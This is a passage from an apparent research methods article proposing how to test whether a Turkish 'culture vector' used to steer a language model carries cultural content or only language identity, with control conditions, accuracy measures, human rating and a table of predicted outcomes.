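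The activations may therefore separate the questions only because they contain information about the words. Qi and colleagues warn against treating the separation as direct evidence that the models encode cultural dependence. They list entity names, templates and translation style among the possible causes.

Always guessing that the answer changes would be right 80 per cent of the time for English and Chinese. A linear probe can also fit almost any labelling of 125 questions, including a random one, because it has thousands of numbers per question to work with. Only accuracy on unseen questions is therefore informative, and those questions should come from unseen templates. "People normally shower in the…" has nearly the same wording for China as for India, so a probe could just recognise the template.

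A fair comparison trains and tests one classifier on word counts and another on activations, using the same questions for both. If the activations do no better, the probe provides no evidence of anything beyond vocabulary. Even if they do better, the advantage could come from grammar or word order. The same baseline would help interpret Khanuja and colleagues' country classifier, since statements without country names still contain words like "olive" and "temple".

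### A protocol for a Turkish vector in an English conversation

Suppose someone writes in English, doesn't say where they live, and should get the answers that suit Turkey. A researcher has a culture vector computed from Turkish text about Turkey minus English text about the United States. To find out what it does, they could compare these conditions on the same questions:

- no steering
- the culture vector
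- about 20 random vectors of the same length
- a pure language vector, computed from Turkish and English versions of the same sentences
- the culture vector with the language direction projected out
- vectors for Greece and Germany, built in the same way as the Turkish one
- no steering, but with "I live in Turkey" in the prompt.

Outputs steered with random vectors need their own quality check, because a random vector can score badly on culture by damaging the text. At a strength of 50, all of Said and Shock's country-steered outputs passed the automatic coherence test, but only 56.5 per cent of those steered along one of the five random directions did.

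One should also check that the language vector turns the replies into Turkish at some strength. If it doesn't, one can learn little from its failure to change their cultural content. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes trying Turkish first for its language vector, then switching to German because the model's knowledge of Turkish was quite limited. The protocol therefore requires a model that writes Turkish well.

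Another useful test is to subtract the culture vector when the prompt names Turkey and check whether Turkish answers become less common. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) ran a similar test with a vector that makes Gemma 2 9B use more analogies. On prompts that naturally invite analogies, subtracting the vector lowered a rating of the analogies from 3.22 to 2.41.

The first measure is the share of replies that stay in English at each steering strength. The second is cultural accuracy on questions with five options, such as one each from Turkey, Greece, Lebanon, Germany and the United States. The options from neighbouring countries would show whether the vector represents Turkey or only the wider region. When accuracy is near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 5 points with 400 questions and about 15 with 40. The researcher should choose the layer and strength using questions that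 are not in the test.

Some questions should be open-ended. When Qi and colleagues trained models to be more consistent across languages, they found no systematic loss of accuracy on GeoMLAMA, which has fixed answer options. But on open questions from BLEnD, one model's accuracy in languages other than English fell by 4.3 points.

Other answers should stay the same. The model should still give the right emergency number for Japan and the right percentage of water in the human body. Exam questions and a fluency rating would show whether steering has damaged its general ability.

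Finally, people from different parts of Turkey should rate the open-ended answers without knowing which condition produced them. They should rate accuracy and stereotyping separately, because Veselovsky and colleagues found that naming the country made answers more stereotypical. Each answer needs several raters, because in Feng and colleagues' study two people rating the same marker differed by an average of 1.8 points on the seven-point scale. The automated ratings differed from the human ones by 2.1 points, so a language model could help rate a larger sample but should not replace the human raters.

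### Which results would support which explanation

The next table gives the pattern that each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Culture vector | Language vector | Projected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly language identity | Replies switch to Turkish; the English ones hardly change | Nearly the same effect | Little effect at any strength |
| Turkish cultural content | More Turkish answers, in English | Changes the language but not the choice of answer | Works about as well as the original, or better |
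| Language as a cue to the country | More Turkish answers, in English | Also more Turkish answers, in English | Weaker effect |
| A push away from the US | Fewer American answers; Greek and German ones rise too | Little effect on the answers | Same pattern as the original |
| General disturbance | Answers scatter and exam scores fall | Similar damage | Similar damage |

If the Turkish culture vector only pushes answers away from the United States, the Greek and German vectors should increase Turkish answers about as much as it does. If random vectors also have the same effect, general disturbance is the likely explanation. A vector that only adds vocabulary would put more Turkish names and dishes into open-ended answers but have little effect on masked texts or questions about customs.

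The third row is the hardest to interpret. A pure language vector could raise the share of Turkish answers because some cultural content got into it, or because the model infers from language identity alone that the user lives in Turkey. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher could add the same vector to a prompt that says "I live in Germany". If the Turkish answers disappear, the model was probably using the language as a cue, which the stated country overrode. If they persist, the vector more likely contains Turkish cultural content.

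Real results may well be mixed. Suppose the model chooses the Turkish option 20 per cent of the time without steering and 50 per cent with the culture vector. The projected vector reaches 40 per cent at its best strength, the language vector 25, the random vectors 20 and the prompt that names Turkey 85. Two thirds of the culture vector's 30-point gain remains after projection, so most of the effect doesn't depend on the language direction.

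The other 10 points were not necessarily due to language, because projection also removes any cultural content that lies along the language direction. The language vector alone added only 5 points, which suggests that some of the loss was cultural, although the combined effect of two vectors need not equal the sum of their separate effects. The 85 per cent shows that the model knows many more of the Turkish answers than the culture vector brings out. Naming Turkey in the prompt would therefore be better whenever the user's country is known, unless the raters found the prompted answers much more stereotypical.
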